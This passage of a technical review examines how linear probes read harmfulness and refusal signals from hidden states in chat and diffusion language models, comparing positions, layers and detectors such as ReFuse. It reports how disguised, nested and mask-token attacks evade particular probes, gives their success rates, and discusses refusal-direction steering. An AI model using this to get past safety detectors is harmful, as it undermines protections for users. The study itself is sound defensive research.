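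With the template, the probe reads position 15 instead of position 10, the token there is the same for every request, and the model receives the format it was trained on. To separate the effects of these changes, a researcher would need to keep the template and read position 10, which Zhao and colleagues call t_inst. None of the four readouts does this, so the rise from 0.693 to 0.908 doesn't show that harmfulness is easier to read in the template than at the end of the request.

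Llorente-Saguer removes final punctuation, which matters most when the probe reads the last token without a template. Otherwise, the probe would have read the state of a full stop in one class and of a word in the other. The classes may still tend to end in different words.

Llorente-Saguer ran four existing detectors on the same test set. ShieldGemma had the most trouble with the safe but alarming prompts in XSTest. Measured against those alone, its TPR was between 0.145 and 0.305. The other three detectors show that neither size nor method decides the result:

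| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | The text | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | The text | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard | Hidden states | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | The text | 0.939 | 0.304 |

Two of the large classifiers beat the probes, although the best readout comes close to Llama Guard 3 with models about an eighth of its size or smaller. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from their harmfulness scores. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, it classified 75% correctly on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the kind of request, and Llorente-Saguer's prompts were mostly plain.

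### The 73° angle

Llorente-Saguer compares two harm directions at the same layer in the four chat models, one from max pooling over the request and one from the last template token. The angle between them averages 73°, ranging from 63° in Gemma-3 to 78° in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer treats the last-token direction as the refusal direction because it uses Arditi and colleagues' method.

The cosine of 73° is about 0.3, which is a small overlap but more than chance would give if all directions were equally likely. In the 12-model tests, a random direction was 88° from the harm direction on average. Part of the 73° angle could also come from the fitting method, because the max-pooled direction was optimised for ranking and the other was a plain mean difference. Under a single readout, those two methods gave directions that differed by 9° on average and by up to 25°.

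Max pooling alone can produce a large angle, even when only one feature is present at one position. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers and each request has two tokens. The first token's hidden state is (0, 0, 5) in every request. The last token's is (0, 0, 0) in harmless requests and (1, −1, 1) in harmful ones.

- **Last token.** The difference between the classes is (1, −1, 1).
- **Maximum.** Harmless requests give (0, 0, 5) and harmful ones give (1, 0, 5), so the difference is (1, 0, 0).

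These two directions are 55° apart. Max pooling misses the change in the second number because that number went down, and the change in the third because another token already had a higher value. Real hidden states have about a thousand numbers or more, many of which could be affected this way. Comparing two individual positions, or comparing mean pooling with the last token, would avoid the problem.

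Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction w from the vectors x given to the probe, then fitted a new probe on what was left:

x′ = x − (w·x)w

AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 with the last-token readout (from 0.999 to 0.601 in Llama-3.2) but hardly changed with max pooling. The last-token probe therefore relies heavily on w, while a max-pooled probe can work without it.

The study also reports that the max-pooled mean difference kept 89% to 98% of its length with the template, and at least 99% without it. These percentages add little evidence of separation beyond the angles, because removing one direction from a vector leaves a fraction of its length equal to the sine of the angle between them. The sines of 63° and 78° are 0.89 and 0.98.

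Despite the 73° angle between them, each direction works well on the other's readout. The max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.983 on last-token states, and the last-token direction had 0.940 on max-pooled vectors. If scores in each class followed a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, turning a direction by 73° would reduce an AUROC of 0.99 to about 0.76. The spread must be uneven, so the angle is a poor guide to how much information two readouts share.

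### One feature or two

Llorente-Saguer concludes that the measurements do not determine whether the readouts reflect one feature or two. If there is one, the model assesses harm once and represents the result differently at different positions. If there are two, the model represents harmfulness in one direction and refusal in another, and both usually rise together because chat models refuse most harmful requests.

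Both accounts can explain why the directions work well when their readouts are swapped. The directions could reflect a single feature or two features that nearly always agree. The test labels record only harmfulness, so the results don't show what happens when the model accepts a harmful request.

Large angles also occur between directions that there is little reason to think have separate functions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had a distinct direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones.

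Nor does a small overlap prove that two features are separate. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use at different positions. The measure is the participation ratio, which uses the variance λ along each principal axis of the data:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. For ten equal variances, it is 10. If one variance is 9 and the other nine are 1, it is 324/90, or 3.6, because half of the variation lies along one axis. At the template token where the user's turn changes to the assistant's, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four chat models. At positions within the text, it was above 33 in the three models with reported values.

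Chance overlaps are larger in such a narrow space. Two random directions in a space of 11 equal dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.3, or an angle of about 73°, compared with a cosine of about 0.03 in 1,000 equal dimensions. An angle of 73° could therefore be unusually small, unusually large or ordinary, depending on the effective number of dimensions, which Llorente-Saguer did not measure.

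Reblitz-Richardson found a direct example of the problem in OLMo-3, where directions for moral content that should have overlapped at the handover token did so less than the chance benchmark. A low overlap between a content direction and any other direction at this position therefore can't show that the content is absent. Comparing two directions from the handover token is safer, but the 73° angle is between a direction from the request and one from the template. The cosine of about 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues report between their harm and refusal directions in Llama 2 also compares a request direction with a template direction.

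The four altered models, which no longer refuse, offer some independent support for a split between harmfulness and refusal. Under max pooling without a template, their AUROC for harm detection was within 0.007 of the original chat models'. Qwen2.5's TPR fell from 0.834 to 0.718, but the probe could clearly still detect harmfulness without refusal. The base models, which had no chat training, gave similar results. The max-pooled probe therefore can't be detecting only refusal, though it could still be relying on the vocabulary of the requests.

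The reply-inversion test is the best evidence for two features, because the two directions changed the same model's answers in different ways. If they were a single signal that took different forms at the two positions, they should have changed the answers in the same way. The features may not be independent, however, because adding the harm direction to ordinary prompts also causes refusals. This would happen if the model first represents harm near the end of the request and then uses that information to form a refusal in the template.

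Whichever account is right, an operator can't assume that a harm direction will stay accurate when the readout or the model changes. In Gemma-3, chat training rotated the max-pooled harm direction by 73°, about the same as the angle between the two readouts. On the chat model, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the chat model's own direction. But at a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own.

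## Layers in causal chat models

The last token of a prompt can attend to the whole request, but its hidden state builds up that information layer by layer. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on the layer as well as the position. Studies differ on the layer at which harm becomes detectable, partly because they measure different things.

### How information reaches the last token

Attention in layer l + 1 uses the hidden states that layer l produced. If position 10 in the earlier example first holds some information after layer l, position 15 can hold it after layer l + 1 at the earliest, or later if the information passes through another template token. Information that first appears at position 10 in the final layer can't reach position 15.

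Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, traced this kind of movement in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each. They used pairs of sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam" and "John studied hard, yet he was unable to pass the exam", and had the model fill in "able" or "unable". While the model processed one sentence, they replaced its internal vectors at one position and layer with those from the other sentence, and measured how much the model's answer changed.

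In Llama, replacing the vectors at the word "so" or "yet" changed the answer in the early and lower-middle layers, but not later. At the last token, replacing a layer's output had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer at around layer 15. Probe results were similar: some probes at "so" or "yet" were almost perfect as early as layer 3, while most probes at the last token became accurate only after layer 11. The information seems to be located at the word that carries it in the early layers and to reach the last token near the middle of the network.

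Bhattacharyya and Wein also conclude that the higher layers only pass the decision on, because replacements in those layers cannot reverse the answer. This may be true of what a single attention step adds, but it cannot be true of the complete hidden state at the last token, because the final layer's state at that token alone determines the answer.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested many combinations of layer and position. They fine-tuned models, mainly Llama-3.2-1B, to report a value from their own computation, such as one neuron's activation at an earlier token. A linear regression on the last layer's hidden state produced the reported number. To check that the report depended on the neuron, they replaced the neuron's value with a random one and measured how well the report correlated with the new value.

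After ordinary fine-tuning, this correlation reached 0.86 for neurons in layer 2 at positions near the end of the text, but was at chance level for neurons in late layers at earlier positions. Training on replaced values helped most in the middle layers. Late-layer neurons remained difficult, perhaps because too few layers were left to carry the value to the end. Fine-tuning changed the weights most in the feed-forward network of the neuron's own layer and the attention step of the next layer, which fits the rule that information needs at least one more layer to move. But fine-tuning created this route, so the experiment does not show where an ordinary chat model moves information about harm.

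The delay makes a probe curve taken only at the last token ambiguous. Suppose harm is readable at position 10 from layer 6 in one model and from layer 12 in another, and in both models the signal reaches the last token, position 15, in layer 14. Probes at position 15 would start working at layer 14 in both, although one model represents harm six layers earlier than the other. Information about "kill" and "neighbour" might also reach the last token separately and be combined only there, in which case position 10 might never hold a readable harm signal. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to run the same kind of probe at both positions in every layer.

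### Harm curves with different shapes

Three studies followed harm through the layers at or just after the end of the prompt:

- Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted a separate harm direction in each layer with linear discriminant analysis, the corrected mean difference that Ermellino and colleagues used. They then took the cosine between that direction and the hidden state.
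- Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, trained a small two-layer neural network on each layer. Unlike a linear probe, it can combine the numbers in a hidden state nonlinearly.
- Hoffend (2025), in a forum report, trained no probe. The report compares three versions of a prompt: a harmless one, a paraphrase of it, and a harmful one. The score is the cosine distance from the harmless version to the harmful one, minus the distance from the harmless version to its paraphrase.

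| Study | Models | Position | Result by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B, Qwen3-8B | Last token of the prompt | The average cosine for harmful prompts rises through layers 8 to 32. In Llama it starts near 0 and ends at about 0.4 or more. |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Last token of the prompt | Detection is minimal before layer 1, strong after it, and nearly perfect by AUROC in deeper layers. |
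| Hoffend | Llama-3.1-70B, 80 layers | A space added after the prompt | For plain harmful prompts, the score peaks at layers 75 to 77 and then loses 6% to 13%. For disguised ones, it peaks at layer 66 and then loses 51%. |

In Llorente-Saguer's appendix, the harm curve for the small Qwen2.5 model, which has 24 layers, dips across layers 2 to 20 rather than rising steadily. A layer that works well in one model may therefore be a poor choice in another.

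### Why the curves disagree

The largest conflict is between a harm signal that is strong after one layer and one that stays near zero until layer 8. Both are measured at the last token, so token position alone can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a cosine measures how large the harm signal is relative to the rest of the hidden state, while a classifier's AUROC measures how well the signal separates the classes.

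Suppose the hidden state is (10, 0) for harmless requests and (10, 0.5) for harmful ones. All prompts share the 10, for example because each ends in the same template token. The harmful state has a cosine of only 0.05 with the harm direction (0, 1), but a probe with a threshold of 0.25 on the second number separates the classes perfectly. If the second number grows to 5 in a later layer, the cosine rises to 0.45 but the probe's accuracy stays the same.

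Detection can get worse even as the cosine rises, because the cosine doesn't measure the spread within each class. If scores are normally distributed in each class, a gap of 0.1 between the class averages with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an AUROC above 0.999, while a gap of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives 0.92.

Normalising each hidden state to unit length, as cosine similarity does, removes differences in size between layers and prompts. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests on Llama, this raised the average F1 over eight benchmarks from 85.1% to 86.3%.

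The training data also differ. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 1,000 sexually explicit image descriptions and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. They matched the structure of the two sets, but a few words could still separate them, and one attention step is enough to bring traces of those words to the last token. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained on WildGuardMix, a broader set that includes disguised requests. Early layers were weaker on this harder task, where using only layers 1 to 10 of Llama gave an F1 of 80.4%, compared with 84.9% for layers 22 and above.

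Some of the rise at a fixed token is unavoidable. Hoffend reads the same space character after every prompt, so before the first layer its vector is identical in all three versions and every distance is zero. For plain harmful prompts, the score grows from about 0.002 in the first layer to about 0.35 in the last. This growth could reflect differences in topic or length as well as harm, since any difference between the prompts reaches that position through attention, though Hoffend takes it as evidence that the model comprehends intent.

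The last layers also help predict the next token. Some of Hoffend's harmless versions are ordinary questions that a chat model would normally answer, such as which chemicals students should keep apart. If the model refuses the harmful versions, the difference in the last layers may partly reflect whether the model is about to answer or refuse.

Mohammad and Bayazıt offer a theoretical argument that their average curve rises, but it assumes the result, because one of its premises is that harmful prompts move further along the harm direction with depth. The support for the rise therefore comes from the measurements.

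One of those measurements, an F1 of 80.6% on Llama when their detector read the first token, conflicts with the causal mask. If that token belongs to the template, the detector must give every prompt the same answer. A constant answer can't score above 50% on their version of F1, which averages the scores for the two classes. If they meant the first word of the request, that word alone must have separated most of the prompts. Either way, the numbers need checking before anyone relies on differences of one or two points.

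### Disguised requests

The three studies disagree most about requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's results for Llama, disguised requests cross a fixed threshold at layer 7.4 on average, earlier than direct harmful requests, which cross it at layer 14.2. The cosine for disguised requests rises in 83% of layer-to-layer steps, compared with 79% for direct requests and 49% for harmless prompts.

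Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the steady rise to disguised prompts revealing their purpose gradually. They confuse the order of the text with the depth of the network. The last token can attend to the entire prompt in the first layer, even if the purpose becomes clear only late in the text. An early crossing would make more sense if the probe had learned to recognise the style of disguised prompts, which the training data contained.

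Liu and colleagues trained their probes without disguised prompts, and at certain depths the probes failed to detect some of them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text added before a harmful request left detection high in the early layers but lowered it sharply in the deeper ones. Text added after the request mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers, and no layer was reliable for every kind of change.

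Liu and colleagues report that changes in framing reduced refusals by 41% but middle-layer probe performance by only 6%, and they conclude that late layers often override a safety signal in the middle layers. However, their layer-by-layer detection rate counts how many harmful prompts score above a fixed threshold, usually 0.5. Added text could lower all the scores and leave harmful and harmless prompts just as easy to separate. Measuring AUROC on harmful and harmless prompts with the same added text would show whether the information is lost or the scores have only shifted.

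Hoffend's late decline is also hard to interpret because the unusual format of the disguised prompts could by itself produce the peak and the fall. In the sample of these prompts printed in the report, the supposedly harmless version and the harmful one make the same request, and the harmful one only adds a false instruction. The score for that pair therefore measures the effect of the added instruction. Hoffend acknowledges that the experiment lacks harmless prompts with similar added text.

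### One layer or many

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. It uses activations at the last prompt token. The single-layer baseline is a logistic regression on the layer that did best in validation. One multi-layer method feeds the linear scores from all layers into a second logistic regression. The other, also called Geometry-Lite, summarises three kinds of score across the layers: distance to the class averages, distance to similar examples, and position relative to a linear boundary.

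| Measure | Best single layer | Linear scores, all layers | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all benchmarks | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.955 |
| AUROC, three hard benchmarks | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
| AUROC, benchmark absent from training | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.898 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, all benchmarks | 0.341 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, three hard benchmarks | 0.200 | 0.187 | 0.206 |

One well-chosen layer ranks prompts from familiar sources almost as well as several layers do. Using several layers helps more when the prompts come from a new source or when the false positive rate must be low. But on the hard benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate, using several layers has almost no advantage, and all three methods miss about four in five harmful prompts.

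Results also differed between model families, which the averages don't show. At a 1% false positive rate on all benchmarks, Geometry-Lite raised the true positive rate from 0.229 to 0.420 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It did worse than the single layer in all three Gemma models, and in the largest it lowered the rate from 0.369 to 0.289.

The final layer is a reasonable default but not always the best one. Its average AUROC was 0.933, compared with 0.941 for the layer chosen by validation. Choosing the layer by validation raised the AUROC by about 0.015 in each of the Gemma models but made no difference in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the AUROC was 0.947 either way.

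Mohammad and Bayazıt found a similarly small gain from using all layers. Their detector, HERALD, turns the cosine curve into seven numbers, including its final value, average, total rise and the layer where it first crosses a threshold. In Llama, it scored 86.3%, compared with 85.5% for the best single layer and 85.9% for the best eight. Random directions scored 77.2%, so the learned directions added only about nine points.

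How the detector combines layers mattered more when harmless text followed the request. Adding 200 tokens of such text lowered the standard version's score from 86.3% to 81.5%. The score of a version that used the highest cosine in any layer fell less, from 85.9% to 83.8%.

The two papers differ on why more layers help. Mohammad and Bayazıt emphasise the shape of the curve, especially the layer where it crosses the threshold. Sim and Park attribute the benefit to how far, and in how many layers, a prompt stays on the unsafe side of the boundary. A prompt that scores 2 points on the unsafe side in every layer is easy to classify, even though its score never moves. In their tests, features measuring this distance and persistence reached an AUROC of 0.954 alone, compared with 0.900 for features measuring movement towards the unsafe side and 0.851 for features describing the curve's shape.

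Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers group their features. Sim and Park count the net change from the first layer to the last as a feature of position, while Mohammad and Bayazıt count it as part of the trajectory. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that the overall rise is useful.

The evidence for the threshold-crossing layer is also inconsistent. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's results for Llama, adding this feature last raised F1 by 0.2 points, but removing it from the full set lowered F1 by 0.9. These two changes should be almost equal. Sim and Park's evidence for position is stronger because it covers more models and the position features alone nearly match the full detector.

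Sim and Park found that optimised linear boundaries separated the training benchmarks much better than distances to the class averages did. But when they left out each of the three hard benchmarks in turn and tested on it, the distances did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.825. If a layer looks best with an optimised probe, some of its lead may therefore come from how closely the probe fits the training benchmarks.

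### Attention output, MLP output or residual stream

A probe can also read what one part of a layer adds instead of the complete hidden state. If a(i, l) is the output of the attention step and m(i, l) is the output of the feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, then:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The complete state, or residual stream, is therefore a running total, while the attention and MLP outputs contain only what the current layer adds.

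Suppose attention in layer 12 adds a harm signal of length 1 to the last token's hidden state, and no other layer changes that signal. A probe on attention outputs would detect it only in layer 12, while a probe on the residual stream could detect it from layer 12 onwards. If the rest of the hidden state then grows from length 5 to length 50, the cosine between the hidden state and the harm direction falls from about 0.2 to 0.02, even though the signal hasn't changed. A fall in cosine in late layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has removed the signal.

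In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) compared attention outputs with the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes for 55 categories of harm, with ten harmful prompts per category and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. They tested the probes on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems, both new sources, and took the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt.

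| Part of the layer | Accuracy on held-out data | Accuracy on new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The advantage on held-out data is too small to matter with so few prompts. The attention output did better on new sources, but guessing would give 0.5, and telling dangerous requests from school mathematics should be easy. Probes on attention outputs recognised HarmBench prompts best in the middle layers and often labelled them safe in the first and last layers. Probes on the residual stream generally recognised few of these prompts and did best somewhat below the middle.

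The training method may explain some of the poor transfer. Shah and colleagues trained the probe on every token of a prompt, so a word like "the" in a harmful request got the harmful label even if the harmful part came later. The probe has to learn from other differences between the prompts in such cases. In one middle layer, the words that scored highest for the weapons category included "the" and "Halifax".

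There is less evidence about MLP outputs, since none of these studies trained a harm probe on them. Bhattacharyya and Wein found that replacing a single MLP output barely changed the choice between "able" and "unable", while replacing an attention output or a complete layer output did. That suggests no single MLP output was decisive in their task. Harm could still be detectable in MLP outputs, because several layers may add overlapping information, and replacing one layer's output leaves the rest in place. Comparing attention, MLP and complete layer outputs at the same positions, with the same prompts, would show whether attention brings an already formed harm signal to the last token or whether the MLPs there compute it from separate information.

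## Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream can chat like decoder models, but they usually use bidirectional attention. Comparing them with decoders is therefore the closest available test of how the attention mask affects safety signals, although the two also differ in training and in how they generate text.

### How LLaDA fills in a reply

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. The larger version has 8 billion parameters. For each training text they picked a random rate t between 0 and 1 and replaced each token with a placeholder with probability t. The model then had to predict the hidden tokens, with the loss

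L = −(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | the partly hidden text), summed over the hidden positions i

BERT's training hides a fixed share of each text, while LLaDA's hides anywhere from almost none to almost all of it, so LLaDA also learns to fill in texts that are almost entirely hidden. In chat training, Nie and colleagues left the prompt intact and hid only tokens in the reply.

To answer a request, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a chosen number of placeholders. At each step it predicts tokens for all the placeholders at once, keeps some of them, such as the most confident predictions, and turns the rest back into placeholders. With the earlier 15-token prompt and an 8-token reply, it could fill two positions in each of four steps, and might fill position 20 before position 17.

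This lets a probe read hidden states at the reply positions before the reply contains any words. All placeholders start from the same vector, so any difference between requests at those positions must have arrived through attention. A decoder has no such states, because it processes each reply position only after choosing a token for it.

Reading a hidden state from a diffusion language model also requires choosing a denoising step. LLaDA recomputes every hidden state at every step, including those of the prompt, whose tokens can attend to the growing reply. LLaDA has 32 layers plus an embedding layer, so the 23 positions in this example produce 23 × 33 × 4 = 3,036 hidden states over four steps, compared with 759 in a single pass.

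Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder, and trained the model to fill gaps in another 580 billion tokens of text. They kept the decoder's arrangement, in which the state at position i predicts the token at position i + 1. Dream therefore predicts the first token of its reply from position 15, the last template token, while LLaDA predicts it from the placeholder at position 16. A probe at position 16 reads the state that predicts the first reply token in LLaDA but the second in Dream.

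### What Dream keeps from its causal training

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between the hidden states of consecutive layers at each position in LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5. In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13, and the largest changes come in layers 24 to 31. In Dream and Qwen2.5, it drops as early as layers 2 to 6, with no such plateau, and the two models' curves follow each other closely.

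The study also compared the states of neighbouring tokens within a layer, using "recency bias" to mean large changes from one token to the next. LLaDA shows little recency bias in the first half of the network, where neighbouring states have a similarity above 0.9. Dream and Qwen2.5 show it at every depth. Placeholders start out identical, which could raise the similarity in LLaDA, but Dream has placeholders too.

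Goel and colleagues tested whether the plateau layers matter by skipping some of the layers that changed the state least. The table shows the share of its original accuracy each model kept on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA, chat | Dream, base | Dream, chat | Qwen2.5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 101% | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 18% | 42% |
| 6 | 94% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

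LLaDA can do without six of its 32 layers on this task, while Dream and Qwen2.5 mostly fail.

LLaDA and Dream have the same kind of mask and a similar training objective, yet Dream's hidden states look more like those of Qwen2.5, the decoder it came from. So training history matters as well as the mask. Dream's diffusion training used 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5, which may be too little to reorganise the network. However, the comparison has only one model of each kind, and LLaDA also differs from the other two in its data and number of layers.

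Harm may still be readable in LLaDA's early layers despite the plateau. A probe can perfectly separate the states (10, 0) and (10, 0.5) from the earlier example, even though their similarity is 0.999. Small changes between layers can also add up. If each of the 12 transitions from layer 1 to layer 13 had a similarity of 0.95 and moved the state in a new direction, the similarity between layers 1 and 13 would be 0.95¹², or about 0.54.

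Dream's computation also differs from Qwen2.5's. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) estimated how much each connection in both models contributed to the right answer on four tasks. They kept the 1,000 strongest connections and calculated their average depth, weighted by contribution.

| Task | Average layer in Qwen2.5 | Average layer in Dream |
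|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name in a short story | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Give a year later than the one in the prompt | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Fill a gap between two passages | 13.7 | 3.8 |

The earlier text is enough to solve the first two tasks, and on these Dream's average depth stays within about four layers of Qwen2.5's. The other two tasks depend on the whole sequence, and on these Dream's average depth is about ten or more layers earlier than Qwen2.5's. Kong and colleagues found the same large shift in a second pair, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA. They analysed only examples that both models solved, about a fifth of the total for the arithmetic task.

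The result suggests that a decoder's best probe layer may not be the right one to reuse in a diffusion model made from it, although none of the four tasks involves harm. The layer might still work for requests whose intent is clear from a few words, but fail for those whose intent depends on the relationship between distant parts. Training the same harm probe on Qwen2.5 and Dream, at every layer and position, would test the effect of the attention mask better than comparing LLaDA with an unrelated decoder.

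### A refusal direction from before the request

The opening template tokens are uninformative in a decoder, but a bidirectional mask allows them to reflect the request. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. The study covered LLaDA, its later version LLaDA-1.5, and MMaDA, a diffusion model that also handles images.

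For every layer and template position, the researchers took the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had done in decoders. LLaDA's template has six tokens before the request and seven after it. The researchers then tested how strongly the directions from these pre-instruction and post-instruction tokens influenced refusals. In all three models, the best direction came from a post-instruction token, but the best one from a pre-instruction token worked about as well. The two differed by at most six percentage points on two measures of the models' answers.

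In the two LLaDA models, the effective directions came from a few positions and from middle to late layers, so bidirectional attention alone doesn't make every template token equally useful. The direction also worked across English and Chinese in LLaDA, so it probably doesn't depend on particular English words.

It is unclear whether the opening tokens carry harmfulness or refusal. Shnaidman and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused, so harmfulness and refusal coincided in their examples. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' test at these positions would help separate the two properties.

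The direction from LLaDA had no measurable effect in Llama-3-8B, a causal model. Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that safety representations depend on the architecture. But separately trained models don't share a coordinate system for their hidden states, so a direction from one would usually be meaningless in the other even if both used causal attention. Moving a direction between Qwen2.5 and Dream would be more informative, because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

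### Reading a reply before it exists

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained separate harm probes on the prompt and the empty reply. For the prompt probe, they ran the prompt through the model without placeholders and averaged the final-layer states over the prompt. For the response probe, they added 256 placeholders and averaged the final-layer states over those positions only, before the model filled in any of them.

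Both probes used the same 2,048 examples, half harmful and half harmless, with a fifth set aside for validation and testing. The harmful examples were all plain requests, so the probes were not trained on attacks. In LLaDA, the prompt probe classified 96.6% of held-out examples correctly, and the response probe 96.1%.

Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two scores, each between 0 and 1:

s = λ·p_prompt + (1 − λ)·p_response

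ReFuse rejects a request if s reaches a threshold τ. Hazimeh and colleagues chose λ and τ on the validation examples. Suppose the two scores count equally and τ is 0.4. A request that scores 0.05 on the prompt and 0.95 on the empty reply has an s of 0.5, so ReFuse rejects it. ReFuse also rejects a request that scores 0.45 on both, which neither probe would flag alone at a threshold of 0.5.

The main test used plain harmful requests and eight kinds of attack. An attack succeeds if the detector lets it through and the model then gives a harmful answer, so the model's own refusals also lower the success rate. The table gives results for LLaDA as percentages, with false refusals in the last two rows.

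| Type of request | No detector | Prompt probe | Response probe | Both (ReFuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13.89 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Requests reworded by another model | 100.00 | 1.67 | 30.00 | 0.56 |
| Requests nested in a harmless-looking context | 100.00 | 23.33 | 39.44 | 14.44 |
| Text mixed with mask tokens | 97.14 | 63.43 | 6.29 | 8.57 |
| Average attack success, all nine sets | 63.29 | 11.27 | 11.58 | 3.31 |
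| Refusals of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Refusals of harmless but alarming questions (XSTest) | 12.22 | 12.22 | 20.00 | 15.56 |

The two probes have almost the same average but miss different attacks. The prompt probe is much better on reworded requests, and the response probe is much better when the prompt mixes text with mask tokens, the placeholders that LLaDA normally fills in. On those mixed prompts, combining the probes works slightly worse than using the response probe alone, because the prompt probe's low score pulls the combined score down.

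Hazimeh and colleagues suggest that the empty reply already reflects what the model is about to write. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the two probes were trained on different data. The response probe's training examples all contained placeholders, while the prompt probe's contained none, so the prompt probe has to average unfamiliar states when it is applied to a mixed prompt. Also training the prompt probe on harmless and harmful mixed prompts would show how much of its weakness comes from this difference.

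A second version of the prompt probe gives direct evidence that placeholders affect the prompt's states. To save a pass through the model, Hazimeh and colleagues trained a probe on the same prompt positions after adding the 256 placeholders. Average attack success rose from 11.27% to 17.63%, and success on mixed prompts rose from 63.43% to 85.71%. Under a causal mask, the two versions would be identical. Under the bidirectional mask, the placeholders made harmful intent harder to detect from the prompt, at least for a probe that uses the mean of the final-layer states.

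#### False refusals

ReFuse rejects few ordinary tasks. XSTest is harder, with harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. Each set in this test had 180 prompts, so the rise from 12.22% to 15.56% is six more refusals, four of them for questions about historical events. A rule that rejected a request whenever either probe flagged it had an average attack success of 3.74%, close to ReFuse's 3.31%, but refused 20% of the XSTest prompts. Combining the scores therefore mainly reduces false refusals.

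More complex classifiers lowered attack success further but refused more XSTest questions. When Hazimeh and colleagues set the thresholds so that every version refused 15.56% of these questions, attack success was 2.84% with a small neural network and 3.01% with a small transformer that read every position separately. A linear classifier therefore seems able to read most of the useful information in these states, even after averaging.

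#### Weaker results on Dream

On LLaDA-1.5, ReFuse reduced average attack success from 61.05% to 3.99%, much as it did on LLaDA. Dream was more difficult:

| Type of request, Dream | No detector | Prompt probe | Response probe | Both (ReFuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests nested in a harmless-looking context | 100.00 | 88.89 | 100.00 | 87.22 |
| Text mixed with mask tokens | 94.29 | 79.43 | 44.00 | 22.86 |
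| Average attack success, all nine sets | 44.27 | 20.33 | 32.38 | 13.23 |
| Refusals of ordinary tasks | 1.11 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.48 |
| Refusals of XSTest questions | 28.33 | 28.33 | 32.78 | 33.33 |

The response probe stopped none of the nested attacks on Dream, even though it classified 98.1% of held-out plain requests correctly, a higher share than on LLaDA. The empty reply in Dream clearly contains a harm signal, but what the probe learned of it doesn't generalize to some attacks. Accuracy on plain requests poorly predicted which model would be easier to protect.

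Dream began as a causal model, which may explain part of this. Its final-layer states still predict the following token, so the state that predicts the first word of the reply belongs to the prompt, and the response probe excludes it. However, this is only one state, while the probe averages 256, and differences between Dream's and LLaDA's chat training could also contribute. Both probes use only the mean of the final-layer states, so a natural next step would be to test other layers and single positions in Dream.

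#### Reply length, refusal and determined attackers

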